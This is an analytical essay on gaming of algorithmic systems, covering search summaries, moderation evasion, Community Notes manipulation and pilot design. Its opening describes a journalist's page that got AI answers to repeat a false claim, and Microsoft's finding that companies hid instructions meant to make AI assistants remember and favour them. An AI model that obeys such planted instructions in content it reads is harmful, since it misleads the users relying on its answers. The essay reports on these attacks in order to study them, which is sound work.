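Search engines increasingly answer questions with a language model's summary of several web pages. The Pew Research Center found that in March 2025 American Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits where an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% where none did. They clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of the visits where one appeared. A publisher that depends on advertising therefore gains little from being mentioned in a summary. A company that sells shoes or software may gain a great deal if the summary recommends its product, even if nobody visits its website. The people with the most reason to influence the system may therefore no longer be those who worked hardest to rank well in ordinary search results.

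In a 2024 paper, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues measured the effect of rewriting web pages to make them more prominent in AI-generated answers, a practice they called "generative engine optimization". They built a system that wrote answers from five web pages, and then they changed one page at a time. Adding relevant quotations or statistics increased a page's prominence by up to about 40%. Stuffing it with search terms, an old tactic for raising ordinary search rankings, didn't help. When they added source citations to all five pages at once, the page that had ranked fifth in the search results became 115% more prominent in the answers, and the page that had ranked first became 30% less prominent. An experiment on a single publisher would not have revealed that loss, because it arises only when competitors adapt too.

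By 2026, attempts to influence real products were easy to find. In February, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that falsely ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. Nobody else had written about this imaginary contest, so the stunt is weak evidence about searches for mortgages or running shoes, where thousands of pages compete. But it took him only about 20 minutes, and when gaming takes so little effort, even a small reward can make it worthwhile.

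In the same month, Microsoft reported that it had found about 50 hidden instructions from 31 companies over two months. The instructions were meant to make AI assistants remember those companies as trustworthy and favour them later. Microsoft did not measure how often these attempts succeeded. It said it had added protections to its own assistant, Copilot. Google tells website owners that its AI answers need no special optimisation and that its existing spam rules apply. That may be sound advice for an honest publisher, but it doesn't show how well Google enforces those rules.

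### Scale or stakes?

These cases don't cleanly separate the effect of scale from the effect of stakes, because a publisher can gain more when the pilot covers a larger share of traffic. A larger share also makes the change visible in the publisher's own traffic and gives many more publishers a reason to experiment and copy one another. The same thing happened more slowly with PageRank, as Google's growth made each link more valuable and attracted more buyers. Splitting a test by publisher or by market would expose some publishers to a larger share, but it would also increase their possible gains.

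Comparing publishers under the same ranking could help, because the share is equal and only the stakes differ. Shen estimates that small regional newspapers value an extra view much more than large national ones do. If stakes matter most, the regional papers' headlines should have changed more in July 2022, but Shen doesn't report whether they did. The music experiment is more informative about viewers, since the promise of recommendations changed people's behaviour even though each person listened alone.

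Facebook's two rollouts also suggest that the time people need to adapt depends on what they have to change. The company eventually applied both new rankings to everybody, so both covered the same share of users. Newspapers adjusted their headlines within three weeks in 2022, but the internal report on political parties came 15 months after the 2018 announcement. A party may need longer to change the tone of its campaigning than an editor needs to leave a headline unchanged. The gap is probably smaller than those dates imply, because the report records when the parties told Facebook about their new tactics, which they could have adopted months earlier.

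## Content moderation: do people evade or comply as enforcement spreads?

Most people who break a social network's rules have little at stake. If Facebook deletes an angry comment, the writer loses something that took half a minute to type. A few users have far more to gain, because they sell something the rules forbid, earn a living from a large audience or want to influence an election. In a pilot, the average response to enforcement mostly reflects the people writing angry comments, while much of the harm after launch may come from the sellers and campaigners.

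Suppose a platform tries an automated deletion system on 10,000 users. Ten of them sell banned products, and each posts 20 adverts a month. The others break the rules once every five months on average. During the pilot, the ordinary users halve their rule-breaking, while the sellers reword their adverts so that the system misses them, and each posts 60 a month. Judged by the number of rule-breaking posts, the pilot looks successful, because they fall from about 2,200 a month to 1,600. But if each advert reaches 2,000 people and each rule-breaking post by an ordinary user reaches 20, views of rule-breaking posts rise from about 440,000 a month to 1.2 million.

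### Misspelled tags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for several tags that promoted eating disorders and added warnings to others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how users responded. Many switched to misspelled versions of the restricted tags, such as "thyghgapp", and the misspellings became more complex over time. Participation and support were 15–30% higher in the communities that used these misspellings, and the posts there contained more signs of self-harm.

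The study can't establish that the restrictions backfired. Instagram grew from about 10 million users in late 2011 to 300 million by the end of 2014, and many tags became busier as a result. The people who learned a new spelling were presumably the most committed, so they would look more active and extreme than the old community even if everyone else had left. Because the researchers found posts through their tags, they couldn't count people who had given up or stopped using tags.

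The study shows that a determined community can stay active for years by changing its vocabulary. A trial lasting a few weeks would have recorded only the earliest and simplest misspellings. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes how users later avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether, which left text filters nothing to detect.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) examines the trade-off between avoiding detection and being understood. A heavily disguised word also confuses readers, so evading moderation this way means reaching a smaller audience. A close community can lose fewer readers because its members learn the new words from each other, much as borrowers might share the effort of finding a weak spot. Somebody arguing with strangers under a news article can't count on them to know the new words.

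### Coded language in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements of coded language are scarce. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) analysed 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' recommendation feeds on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video apps. At least 11.05% of them contained coded terms in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech.

That figure is a lower bound for the videos in the sample, but it could still overstate the share of people posting harmful videos who use coded terms, because the sample contains only videos still in circulation. If 5% of harmful videos used coded terms and the apps removed half of the rest, the coded share of what remained would be almost 10%. There is also no earlier figure for the same apps, so the study can't show whether coded language increased as enforcement did.

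According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), people who make such videos now communicate through images and sounds as well as words, and the meanings of those images and sounds change quickly. A detection system could therefore do well in a back-test on last year's videos but miss many of this year's.

Coded language isn't always a response to enforcement. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) followed far-right videos and accounts on TikTok and found that very few disappeared, even when the words or sound were explicitly hateful. People who could post openly had little need to hide from moderators, and may have used codes as in-jokes or to show that they belonged. Counting coded posts will therefore exaggerate evasion unless researchers also know how people spoke before the rule took effect.

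### Deleted comments on Facebook

Platforms have good reasons not to run randomised trials of moderation, which would leave harmful posts up for one group of users and could be exploited by malicious people. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used the way Facebook's system works as a substitute for a trial. Cheng worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

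Facebook's system gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from people who use the default view. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the writer. Comments just above the deletion threshold are very similar to those just below it, so a sudden difference in what their writers do next is probably due to the deletion.

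Facebook deletes some comments that score below the threshold after users report them, and leaves up some that score above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations per person.

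They applied this method to 412 million comments that American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. The table shows the effect of a deletion on people who had not recently broken the rules. Each row gives the total change since the deletion.

| Days since the deletion | Change in comments posted | Change in comments Facebook hid or deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −5.7 | −0.14 |
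| 21 | −4.0 (could be chance) | −0.20 |
| 28 | −2.0 (could be chance) | −0.19 |

People just below the threshold posted an average of 13 comments in the following week, and Facebook took action 0.23 times per person. Deletion therefore reduced commenting by about a third and detected rule-breaking by about half. Part of the early drop in detected violations came from people commenting less. After four weeks they had largely made up for the missing comments but not the missing violations, which suggests that many had moderated their language.

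Most of the reduction in rule-breaking, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call long-lasting, came in the first week and then persisted without growing much. If it had kept growing at the first week's rate, it would have reached 0.47 after four weeks, but the estimate is 0.19. This comparison is rough because the 28-day estimate uses fewer than half as many people as the seven-day one.

Deletion also improved the behaviour of other people in the same discussion. In threads that had 20 or fewer comments when the deletion happened, it prevented about 0.9 later violations by users other than the original writer. Facebook gave these users no sign of the deletion, so they can't have been afraid of punishment or have learned to evade the system. They probably behaved better because they had one less provocation to answer. There was no clear effect in longer threads.

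Hiding comments had no clear effect on anyone's later behaviour. That could be because writers received no warning, but the hidden comments were also milder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about enforcement.

The study's main weakness is that it counts only the violations Facebook caught. Suppose 100 people would each have written another threatening comment. After a warning, 25 of them stop and another 25 reword their threats so that the system misses them. Detected threats fall by half even though actual threats fall by only a quarter.

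### Why the two studies disagree

The Instagram and Facebook findings could both be correct, because each study could barely detect what the other found. Chancellor and colleagues looked for people who kept posting under new tags, so they would have missed many who complied. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted detected violations, so successful evasion would have looked like compliance.

The users also differed in what they lost by complying and how easily they could test the rule. Members of an eating-disorder community on Instagram used the restricted tags to find each other, so obeying the rule meant losing the group. A Facebook user who makes a threat during an argument can usually make the same point without the threat. Instagram users could also easily test the rule by typing in a tag and seeing whether results appeared, while Facebook users learned only that a comment had been removed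 and had to guess which words were responsible.

The studies also differed in length. Chancellor and colleagues had several years of data, while the Facebook study had four weeks of follow-up. A longer Facebook study might have found more evasion, although people with no community to teach them new words might never have bothered. Motive and community seem the most likely explanations for the different results, but two studies that differ in so many ways can't confirm this. Meta could learn more by comparing members of close-knit groups with people commenting among strangers, using the same deletion threshold for both.

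Neither study shows what happens as enforcement spreads. Facebook's system was already in full use, and the Instagram study covers only one platform and has no unrestricted comparison group.

### The Birdwatch pilot

Twitter's Birdwatch, renamed Community Notes in November 2022, offers a better view of a staged rollout because the company publishes the program's code and ratings. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm then uses the ratings to select which notes everybody sees. People who want to spread a false claim or discredit a true one therefore have a reason to vote down accurate notes or vote up misleading ones.

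Twitter's Birdwatch pilot began in the United States in January 2021 and was open to only about 1,000 selected users (Dwoskin 2021, *Twitter's Birdwatch pilot is an experiment in using crowdsourcing to police misinformation*). At first, notes appeared only on a separate website and did not affect how people saw tweets or what Twitter recommended (Twitter, *Introducing Birdwatch, a community-based approach to misinformation*), so manipulators had almost nothing to gain. Twitter knew manipulation would be a challenge, and Mantas (2021) reported that it was considering a "reputation system" to deal with coordinated campaigns.

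*Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports tests by Twitter's own team. After 45 weeks, 7,544 people had submitted about 161,000 ratings. In an April 2022 survey, seeing a note selected by the algorithm made people about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet. In a later A/B test, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share those tweets. These results are useful for understanding readers, but they don't measure how people might try to rig the ratings. Wojcik and colleagues state that analyzing manipulation was beyond the scope of their paper.

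The pilot exposed one weakness. Birdwatch originally recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", and outside researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could exploit this rule. Twitter had replaced it by the time it showed notes to all its American users in October 2022. The researchers found the problem by studying the rule and data, which were public, so they didn't have to wait for anyone to have a reason to attack it.

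The replacement is a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ,

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful and *i*ᵤ is how generous the user is. The algorithm infers each user's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, from past ratings, with positive numbers for one side and negative numbers for the other. It infers the note's slant, *f*ₙ, in the same way. If only people on one side like a note, the product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ accounts for their approval. If people on both sides like it, no single value of *f*ₙ can explain this, so the note's own score, *i*ₙ, has to rise. Twitter displayed notes that scored at least 0.40.

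Wojcik and colleagues also discarded ratings from people whose earlier judgements matched the algorithm's provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar check on note writers removed about half of all raters. Twitter had built in serious protection before the full launch, but had tested it mostly on people with little reason to attack it.

### Manipulation after launch

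By January 2025, contributors had submitted 126.9 million ratings, nearly 800 times as many as in the first 45 weeks. The stakes had also risen, because a note could now substantially reduce the reach of a post by a politician or influencer with a large following.

One apparent case of political manipulation comes from the 2024 British election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together to protect 84 tweets by Conservative politicians and related accounts. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets, and an unusually high proportion of the notes lost their "helpful" status. Nobody has established who ran the accounts. Some of their objections were reasonable, so some of the notes were no loss to readers.

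Influencers can instead ask their followers to vote down a correction. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) analysed a year of Community Notes data for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. One influencer with more than 100,000 followers claimed that Hurricane Milton was "manufactured", then asked followers to vote down the note correcting this. Within an hour the note received a surge of negative ratings, and it later disappeared. Another influencer made 24 such requests in 2024, and half of those posts no longer have a visible note. This suggests that the requests may have worked, but notes also disappear for other reasons, and the analysis doesn't report how often that usually happens.

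The same researchers looked for foreign influence campaigns and found no strong evidence that any had manipulated the ratings effectively. The safeguards may work, or the successful campaigns may have been hard to detect. The gain from removing a note is also smaller than it seems, because notes took a median of 15.6 hours to appear, and by then a post has usually had most of its views.

Simulations suggest that Community Notes could fail suddenly. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the public algorithm on ratings from 10,750 simulated people. The algorithm's filter removed most dishonest raters while they were rare. But once about 12% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, they shifted the consensus enough to get past the filter, and the algorithm published no helpful notes. If real raters behaved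 similarly, a pilot in which 5% were dishonest would give little warning of what would happen at 15%.

X reported roughly 1.3 million contributors in November 2025. Even 12% of them would be more than 150,000 people, so a collapse of the whole system seems unlikely. Individual notes are more vulnerable because the average note had received only about 69 ratings by January 2025, so a small group could supply a large share of the ratings on a note it cared about.

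*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026) found in simulations with real rating data that small coordinated groups could push some lower-quality notes past the threshold of Community Notes' main algorithm. Four of the seven researchers worked on Community Notes, and X added a safeguard before they published. The safeguard checks whether a note still scores well among contributors whom X had asked for ratings, because a group that chooses its own targets has less influence there.

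These simulations covered only the core of the algorithm, without X's other defences. They also left out what happens after a note appears, when many more people see it and can vote it down. Scale can therefore help correct manipulation as well as encourage it. A small pilot might even exaggerate the danger, because it has fewer honest people to outvote a determined group.

The overall figures don't show how much manipulation takes place. Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Organised voting could have contributed, but so could political polarisation or changes by X. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) notes that X has tightened its rating thresholds and, since late 2025, used a second scoring model. Today's system is therefore quite different from the one Twitter piloted.

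The evidence of real manipulation is limited, mainly to one small political network and a number of public appeals by influencers, and nobody measured manipulation during the pilot in a way that would allow a comparison. The evidence fits the view that stakes matter, because the network's five accounts concentrated on an election and didn't need a large crowd. The influencers' appeals depended more on scale, since each follower had little to gain but casting a vote took almost no effort.

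### What platforms would have to release

Meta introduced its own version of Community Notes in the United States in 2025. It later asked its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation policies, which countries to leave out when expanding the program. The Board's advisory opinion, *Community Notes*, says that Meta had "limited data from the U.S. beta rollout" and shared only high-level figures, in confidence. The Board could not assess how well the system worked. It recommended testing for gaming before each launch, starting in countries similar to those where Meta already had data, and giving researchers access to the results.

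Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to publish notes and ratings much as X does, which would let researchers look for coordinated voting on both platforms. Researchers would also need the number of views each post received before and after its note changed status, since a group that removes ten notes from viral posts may do more harm than one that removes a thousand from obscure ones. They would also need to know which accounts the platforms had suspended for coordination, because otherwise they would be studying only the manipulators who weren't caught.

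For automated deletion, the most important missing data are the violations the system doesn't catch. A platform could draw a random sample of all comments before a new system starts and at regular intervals afterwards, and have people judge them by the same rules each time. If one comment in 1,000 breaks the rules, samples of 100,000 comments would reliably detect a halving of violations. Detecting a 20% fall would take about 350,000 comments per sample. The samples would have to include comments the system had deleted. The platform would also need a second set of samples, drawn in proportion to views, because a random sample of comments could easily miss the few accounts with a large audience.

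The platform would also have to disclose when the system began covering each region or group of users, and how many people left or returned under new accounts. People would mostly be evading if detected violations fell while undetected ones rose by a similar amount, and mostly complying if both fell and users stayed. Publishing examples of what the system misses would help people evade it, so the platform could give the comments to vetted researchers and publish only the totals.

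## How to design a pilot that reveals later gaming

People who think a pilot can forecast gaming usually rely on measuring how hard it is for participants to change their behaviour. If a lender knows this for each behaviour its score uses, and knows how much borrowers value approval, it can calculate how they will respond. The Kenyan phone experiment worked this way. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) presents methods that model people's best responses, so a designer can compare rules before launching any, possibly with a single dataset.

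Critics reply that researchers can't measure how hard a trick is to use if nobody has thought of it. The researchers in Nairobi could pay people to send more texts because they already knew that texts affected the score. An American lender listing the ways to game a credit score in 1995 would probably have left out paying to be added as an authorized user on a stranger's credit card.

A lender can find out which side is right about its own system. Before launch, it lists every method of gaming it knows about and how many people it expects to use each one. A year later, it works out how much of its loss from gaming came from methods on the list. If nearly all of the loss did, measuring costs is worth the money. If most of it came from other methods, the lender should spend more on searching for weaknesses and limiting the damage from them.

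### Varying the reward and what people know

A randomised trial can use real rewards and still give people no reason to adapt. Munro (2020), in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic*, gives the example of a shop that wants to send a $5 coupon only to customers who wouldn't otherwise buy. These customers leave products in their online baskets, while committed buyers pay immediately. If the shop hands out coupons at random, nobody can get one by changing their behaviour, and each coupon sent to somebody with an abandoned basket earns the shop an extra $3.75 on average. But when the shop sends coupons to everyone who abandons a basket, half the committed buyers start abandoning theirs too, and the average gain falls to 83 cents.

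A pilot therefore has to give the system's decisions real consequences, and at least some participants, though not necessarily many, should have as much to gain as they would after launch. For $50,000, a lender can offer 10,000 people approvals worth $5 each or 250 people approvals worth $200 each. In the earlier lending example, a borrower acting alone has no reason to look for the weak spot until approval is worth about $73, so only the smaller group could reveal it by searching individually. However, a group of 250 is too small to attract an adviser or to produce many accidental discoveries.

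Even a small reward can change people's behaviour when they know what earns it. Munro ran an online survey in two waves of 316 people, with an optional algebra question. In the first wave everybody received the same fee, and 41% answered correctly. In the second a correct answer earned a $1 bonus, and 59% answered correctly. People who liked maths were 1.9 times as likely as the others to get it right without the bonus, but only 1.5 times as likely with it, so a correct answer became a weaker sign that someone liked maths. The comparison is imperfect because Munro used separate waves instead of assigning the bonus at random, and slightly more people in the second wave said they liked maths.

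A lender can also tell a random group of applicants how the score works, as in the Nairobi study. The main risk is that participants will pass the formula on. To limit this, the lender could score the group using a variant with different weights and disclose only that variant. This test can still miss some gaming, because applicants who learn that payslips count may not know where to buy a forged one.

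A pilot needs to test the reward and disclosure together, because each may matter only when the other is present. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants to four groups and later calculates the share of its decisions that were right.

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Low reward | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| High reward | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The high reward alone lowers accuracy by two percentage points, and disclosure alone lowers it by three. A lender that tested each factor separately and added the losses would expect 67% accuracy when both change, nine points above the actual 58%. If its existing procedure gets 65% of decisions right, it would launch the new score and make less accurate decisions than before.

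The weak spot in the lending example would produce this kind of pattern if approval were worth $5 in the low-reward groups and $50 in the high-reward groups. Only borrowers in the high-reward groups who already knew the trick would then profit from gaming.

Reliably detecting the nine-point shortfall takes about 840 people in each group. A pilot of that size would probably miss both smaller losses, since detecting the three-point loss takes about 3,600 people per group and the two-point loss about 8,000. A lender that can run only two groups should compare the low reward and hidden rule with the high reward and disclosed rule. About 180 people in each would be enough to detect the 14-point difference. The lender would then know that the score was vulnerable, though not whether the higher reward or knowledge of the rule was responsible.

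The 0.58 deserves less weight the longer the rule will stay hidden. Indonesia kept its poverty formula secret, and families hardly changed what they bought. A lender that kept its rule secret might likewise see an accuracy of about 0.70 for years, until somebody leaked the rule or worked it out.

### Paying people to find weaknesses

A high reward doesn't guarantee that anyone in a small pilot will find the weak spot. The lender can pay outsiders to look for it, preferably with a prize for a working method rather than a fee for their time. It can then teach the method to randomly chosen participants and see how many use it.

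The prize has to compete with what the discoverer could earn by keeping the method secret. The man who took $30,000 from a digital lender probably would not have sold his method for $1,000. A daily limit on how much each person can borrow reduces what such a method can earn, so it also makes an honest report more attractive.

A search that finds nothing is only modestly reassuring. If each tester has a one in ten chance of finding a particular weak spot, 20 independent testers will all miss it about 12% of the time. Testers with similar training will look in similar places, so they are more likely to all miss it. Testers also see the system from outside, whereas much of the manipulation in Colombia involved the municipal offices that processed the interviews.

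Language models can do some of this searching cheaply. A model doesn't have to behave like a borrower to find a weak spot, because the lender can check whether the method works. It does have to behave like real borrowers if the lender uses it to predict how many of them would use the method. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) compared a model's responses with those of real readers in an archive of experiments by the news site Upworthy. The raw output recovered only 39% of the effect on humans. Adjusting it with human data closed the gap, but the adjustment works only if simulated and human responses stay related in the same way. A lender can't check this for a new kind of score without a human pilot, so simulation is least trustworthy for new scores, where replacing the pilot would save the most money.

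### Whole towns, longer trials and larger shares

A lender can test whether borrowers share tricks by assigning whole towns to either the new score or the old procedure. A platform can likewise assign whole markets to one version, so that strategic adaptation isn't diluted as it is in small tests.

Randomising by town makes the estimates less precise. Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, point out that a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has an effective sample of at most 100 if it randomises by country. The problem is milder with towns. If 2% of the variation in repayment is between towns, 10,000 borrowers in 20 towns provide about as much information as 900 borrowers assigned individually. The towns may also have too few borrowers for the adviser in the earlier example, who needs 5,000 clients to recover the cost of finding a weak spot.

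A longer pilot gives people time to experiment and copy one another, but it delays the launch, and its announced end date can affect what people do. Borrowers who know that a score will disappear in three months have no reason to spend money on a change that takes a year to pay off. A lender could promise to keep the score for one year in some towns and three years in others, then compare behaviour during the first year. More gaming in the three-year towns would suggest that short trials discourage people from investing in it, while more in the one-year towns would suggest that people are hurrying to benefit before the score ends, like the firms in Lucas's example of a temporary tax credit.

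Raising the pilot share in steps shows whether a system's advantage shrinks as more people encounter it. Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage that splits traffic evenly between the two versions, and comparing the estimated effects at different shares. Suppose a new ranking improves satisfaction by six points at a 1% share, five points at 10% and one point at 50%. Extending a straight line through the last two results gives a loss of four points at full launch. The true result could be better or worse, because some producers may respond only when nearly all their traffic depends on the new ranking.

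Each step also takes time, so a shrinking advantage may only mean that the novelty has worn off. The platform can check by keeping some regions at 10% while others move to 50%. Zheng and Zhao also suggest training each version only on data from its own group, with equal traffic for both. This prevents the old system from shaping the new one's training data, but they warn that it can be prohibitively expensive.

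### Learning from very small changes

In some markets a platform can learn how everyone would respond without making large changes. Wager and Xu consider a platform that pays freelance suppliers for each job. Raising pay for a few suppliers makes them more willing to work, but a test on those few overstates the effect of a general pay rise, because more suppliers would then have to share the same jobs.

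In this method, the platform raises pay slightly for a random half of suppliers and lowers it slightly for the rest. The two changes roughly cancel out, so the market stays as it was, and the difference between the halves shows how strongly individuals respond to pay. The platform then calculates how the whole market would respond, using a model of how suppliers share the available work.

Suppose 1,000 drivers share 10,000 rides a day at $10 a ride, and a 1% increase in expected earnings makes a driver 1% more likely to work. The platform pays half of them $10.10 a ride and the other half $9.90, and finds that the better-paid half work about 2% more. Using this comparison to predict the effect of a 1% pay rise for everybody would give twice the true response. The platform would expect 1% more drivers, but each driver would then get 1% fewer rides and earn no more than before, so the extra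 drivers would have no reason to work. The number of drivers would instead rise by 0.5%, and each would earn 0.5% more.

The estimand (the quantity a study aims to measure) is here *U*′(*p*), the change in the platform's profit *U* for each small change in everyone's pay *p*, once the market has settled. The platform adjusts pay in the profitable direction, then repeats the measurement and adjustment. In one of Wager and Xu's simulations, pay started at 30 and soon approached the best level, about 17.

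*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) extends the idea to changes that a person either gets or doesn't, such as a new feature for sellers. A normal randomised trial measures the direct effect on those who get the feature, with market prices unchanged. The feature also has an indirect effect, because it changes supply or demand and so moves prices for everybody. An experimenter can estimate this indirect effect by adding small random changes to the prices or fees people face. The sum of the two effects approximates the difference between giving the feature to everyone and giving it to no one.

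Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, apply small random changes to gaming itself. Their example is a college with a fixed number of places. Applicants know how the college weighs grades and test scores, and they know last year's cut-off. One applicant who improves her score may win a place, but if everybody does the same, the cut-off rises. The college therefore tells each applicant a slightly different set of weights, along with a small bonus or penalty, and scores her accordingly. For a set of weights β, the estimand is

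d*V*/dβ = ∂*V*/∂β + (∂*V*/∂*s* + ∂*V*/∂*r*) · d*s*/dβ.

*V* is the average outcome the college cares about, *s* is the cut-off that applicants respond to, and *r* is the cut-off that decides who gets in. The first term is the effect of changing the weights while the cut-off stays the same, including applicants' responses to the change. The rest is the effect of the cut-off moving. Once the system has settled, *s* and *r* are equal.

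Sahoo and Wager tested this in simulations based on records of 14,915 American pupils. The college could admit 30% of applicants and wanted those who would study longest. Choosing its weights from an ordinary trial that admitted people at random produced an average of 4.02 months of study per applicant, counting rejected applicants as zero. Allowing for strategic behaviour raised this to 5.10, and also allowing for competition raised it to 5.95. When the aim was to admit academically strong students, the improvement over the ordinary trial was slight, from 2.68 to 2.77 on a different scale. Each of the 50 rounds used a million simulated applicants, so a real college's estimates would be much less precise.

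Small changes reveal only how people respond near the current conditions. If approval is worth $5, raising or lowering that by 50 cents will not reveal gaming that begins at $73. Sahoo and Wager's method requires responses to vary smoothly, and they assume the system has enough randomness for this to happen. The method suits a system whose rule people already know, but it is a poor way to search for hidden weaknesses.

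Munro instead suggests trying quite different rules one after another, using the results to choose the next. This can find rules that an ordinary A/B test would miss. In the coupon example, the shop does best by giving a coupon to only 75% of people who abandon their baskets. Other customers then have less reason to abandon theirs just to get a coupon, and profit per customer rises from $5.63 to $5.70. But each new rule takes engineering work, and people need time to adjust to it. If the shop moves on too quickly, it will measure their response to the previous rule.

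### Measuring gaming after launch

A holdout can show whether a system is still better than the procedure it replaced. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants a year and approves half of them, and about 20% of its borrowers default. If it keeps 5% of applicants on the old procedure, it can reliably detect a difference of about 2.3 percentage points in the default rate. A holdout is less useful where producers change their work for everyone, as political parties may have done on Facebook.

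The lender also needs an outcome measure that carries no reward, like the second exam in Chicago. Borrowers can game early repayment by repaying several small loans to qualify for a large one and then disappearing. The lender could verify the income of a random sample of borrowers after making its decisions, and promise that the results won't affect them. It would have to keep that promise, or people would start preparing for the check.

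Many companies monitor their systems' input data for changes, known as drift. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, warn that detecting drift doesn't show how it affects the model. They recreate the change in older data with known outcomes to estimate how well the model is working now. Their method separates changes in the population from faults in the data, but isn't designed for changes that the model itself causes. Monitoring inputs can also miss a problem altogether. In simulations from *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026), accuracy sometimes fell although the inputs looked the same.

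*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes drift with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from drift that a model's own decisions cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector called CheckerBoard that tells them apart by deliberately varying the decisions. For example, a lender could approve people with irregular phone top-ups and reject people with regular ones for a month, then do the opposite the next month. If approval attracts more applicants of the approved kind, the number of each kind will rise and fall with the switches, whereas drift caused by an ageing population wouldn't follow that pattern.

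In simulated data, the method reliably detected strong effects but raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, even though the statistical test used a 1% threshold. On a real loan dataset with artificial responses added, it found all but the weakest effects. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real examples of people responding to a model, so the method's performance in practice is unknown.

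The method also requires the lender to make some wrong decisions on purpose, which would be hard to justify for anything more serious than a small loan. It works less well when the real model handles most cases, and it can't detect anything once people have finished adapting, because their behaviour is no longer changing. A lender would therefore need to use it soon after launch.

A change that follows the switches doesn't prove gaming. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a model can change people's behaviour without deliberate manipulation. Good borrowers may apply because they hear that the lender now approves people like them. To tell this from gaming, the lender has to see whether the new applicants repay.

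### Participants, ethics and new tools

A pilot with real stakes can harm participants. Someone who can't repay a $200 loan may damage their credit record, and an honest applicant may lose a loan because others gamed the score. The lender could promise not to report defaults, but defaulting would then be less harmful to borrowers than after launch, so the pilot might exaggerate the problem. A better protection is to let rejected participants reapply under the old procedure. This would weaken the incentive to game the new score, but only for people the old procedure would approve.

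People who agree to take part may also differ from later users. Suppose 60% of applicants agree, and the score gets 70% of decisions right among them but would get only 50% right among the rest. Its overall accuracy would then be 62%. Adjusting for age or income won't correct the pilot's estimate if the people who refuse are those planning to submit false documents. A lender can look for this problem by varying the payment for taking part. If accuracy falls as a larger payment attracts more reluctant people, it will probably be lower still among those who refuse.

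A lender can estimate how much accuracy its credit score might lose to a gaming tool that doesn't exist yet, even though no pilot can measure gaming with that tool. Suppose the score uses a written letter from each applicant. The lender takes old applications, shuffles the letters at random among them and recalculates the scores. If accuracy falls from 0.72 to 0.66, the lender would lose roughly 0.06 if a new tool made the letters meaningless and the score still relied on them. The loss would be greater if bad borrowers used the tool more than good ones. The lender can repeat this test for every input that software might one day fake, without guessing how the software would work.

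### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and hiring software, on real people before launch. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, a company needs a test plan approved by the national authority, though in most countries it can assume approval if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without being disadvantaged. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and is liable for any damage. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more.

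These safeguards don't limit how much a participant can gain. A lender could still offer full-sized loans to people who consent. The safeguards mainly reduce what participants can lose, so they may encourage some gaming. A participant caught submitting a forged payslip may still face prosecution, but one who only tries out different answers can withdraw and ask the lender to delete her data. Deleting it could also remove evidence the lender needs to understand what she did.

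In practice, the rules probably still push companies towards low stakes. A lender can reverse a rejection by making the loan, but can't easily reverse a loan the borrower has already spent. Liability also makes large rewards less attractive. The clearest restriction applies to the police, who may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. Neither such a test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, so they have almost nothing to lose.

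The consent rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 61*, require a company to tell participants the test's nature, objectives and expected duration. The company doesn't have to reveal the scoring formula, so a lender could still compare hidden and disclosed rules. But participants will know that the test is temporary, and even a full year may be too short to reveal later gaming. In Colombia, manipulation of the poverty score kept growing for about three years after officials received the formula.

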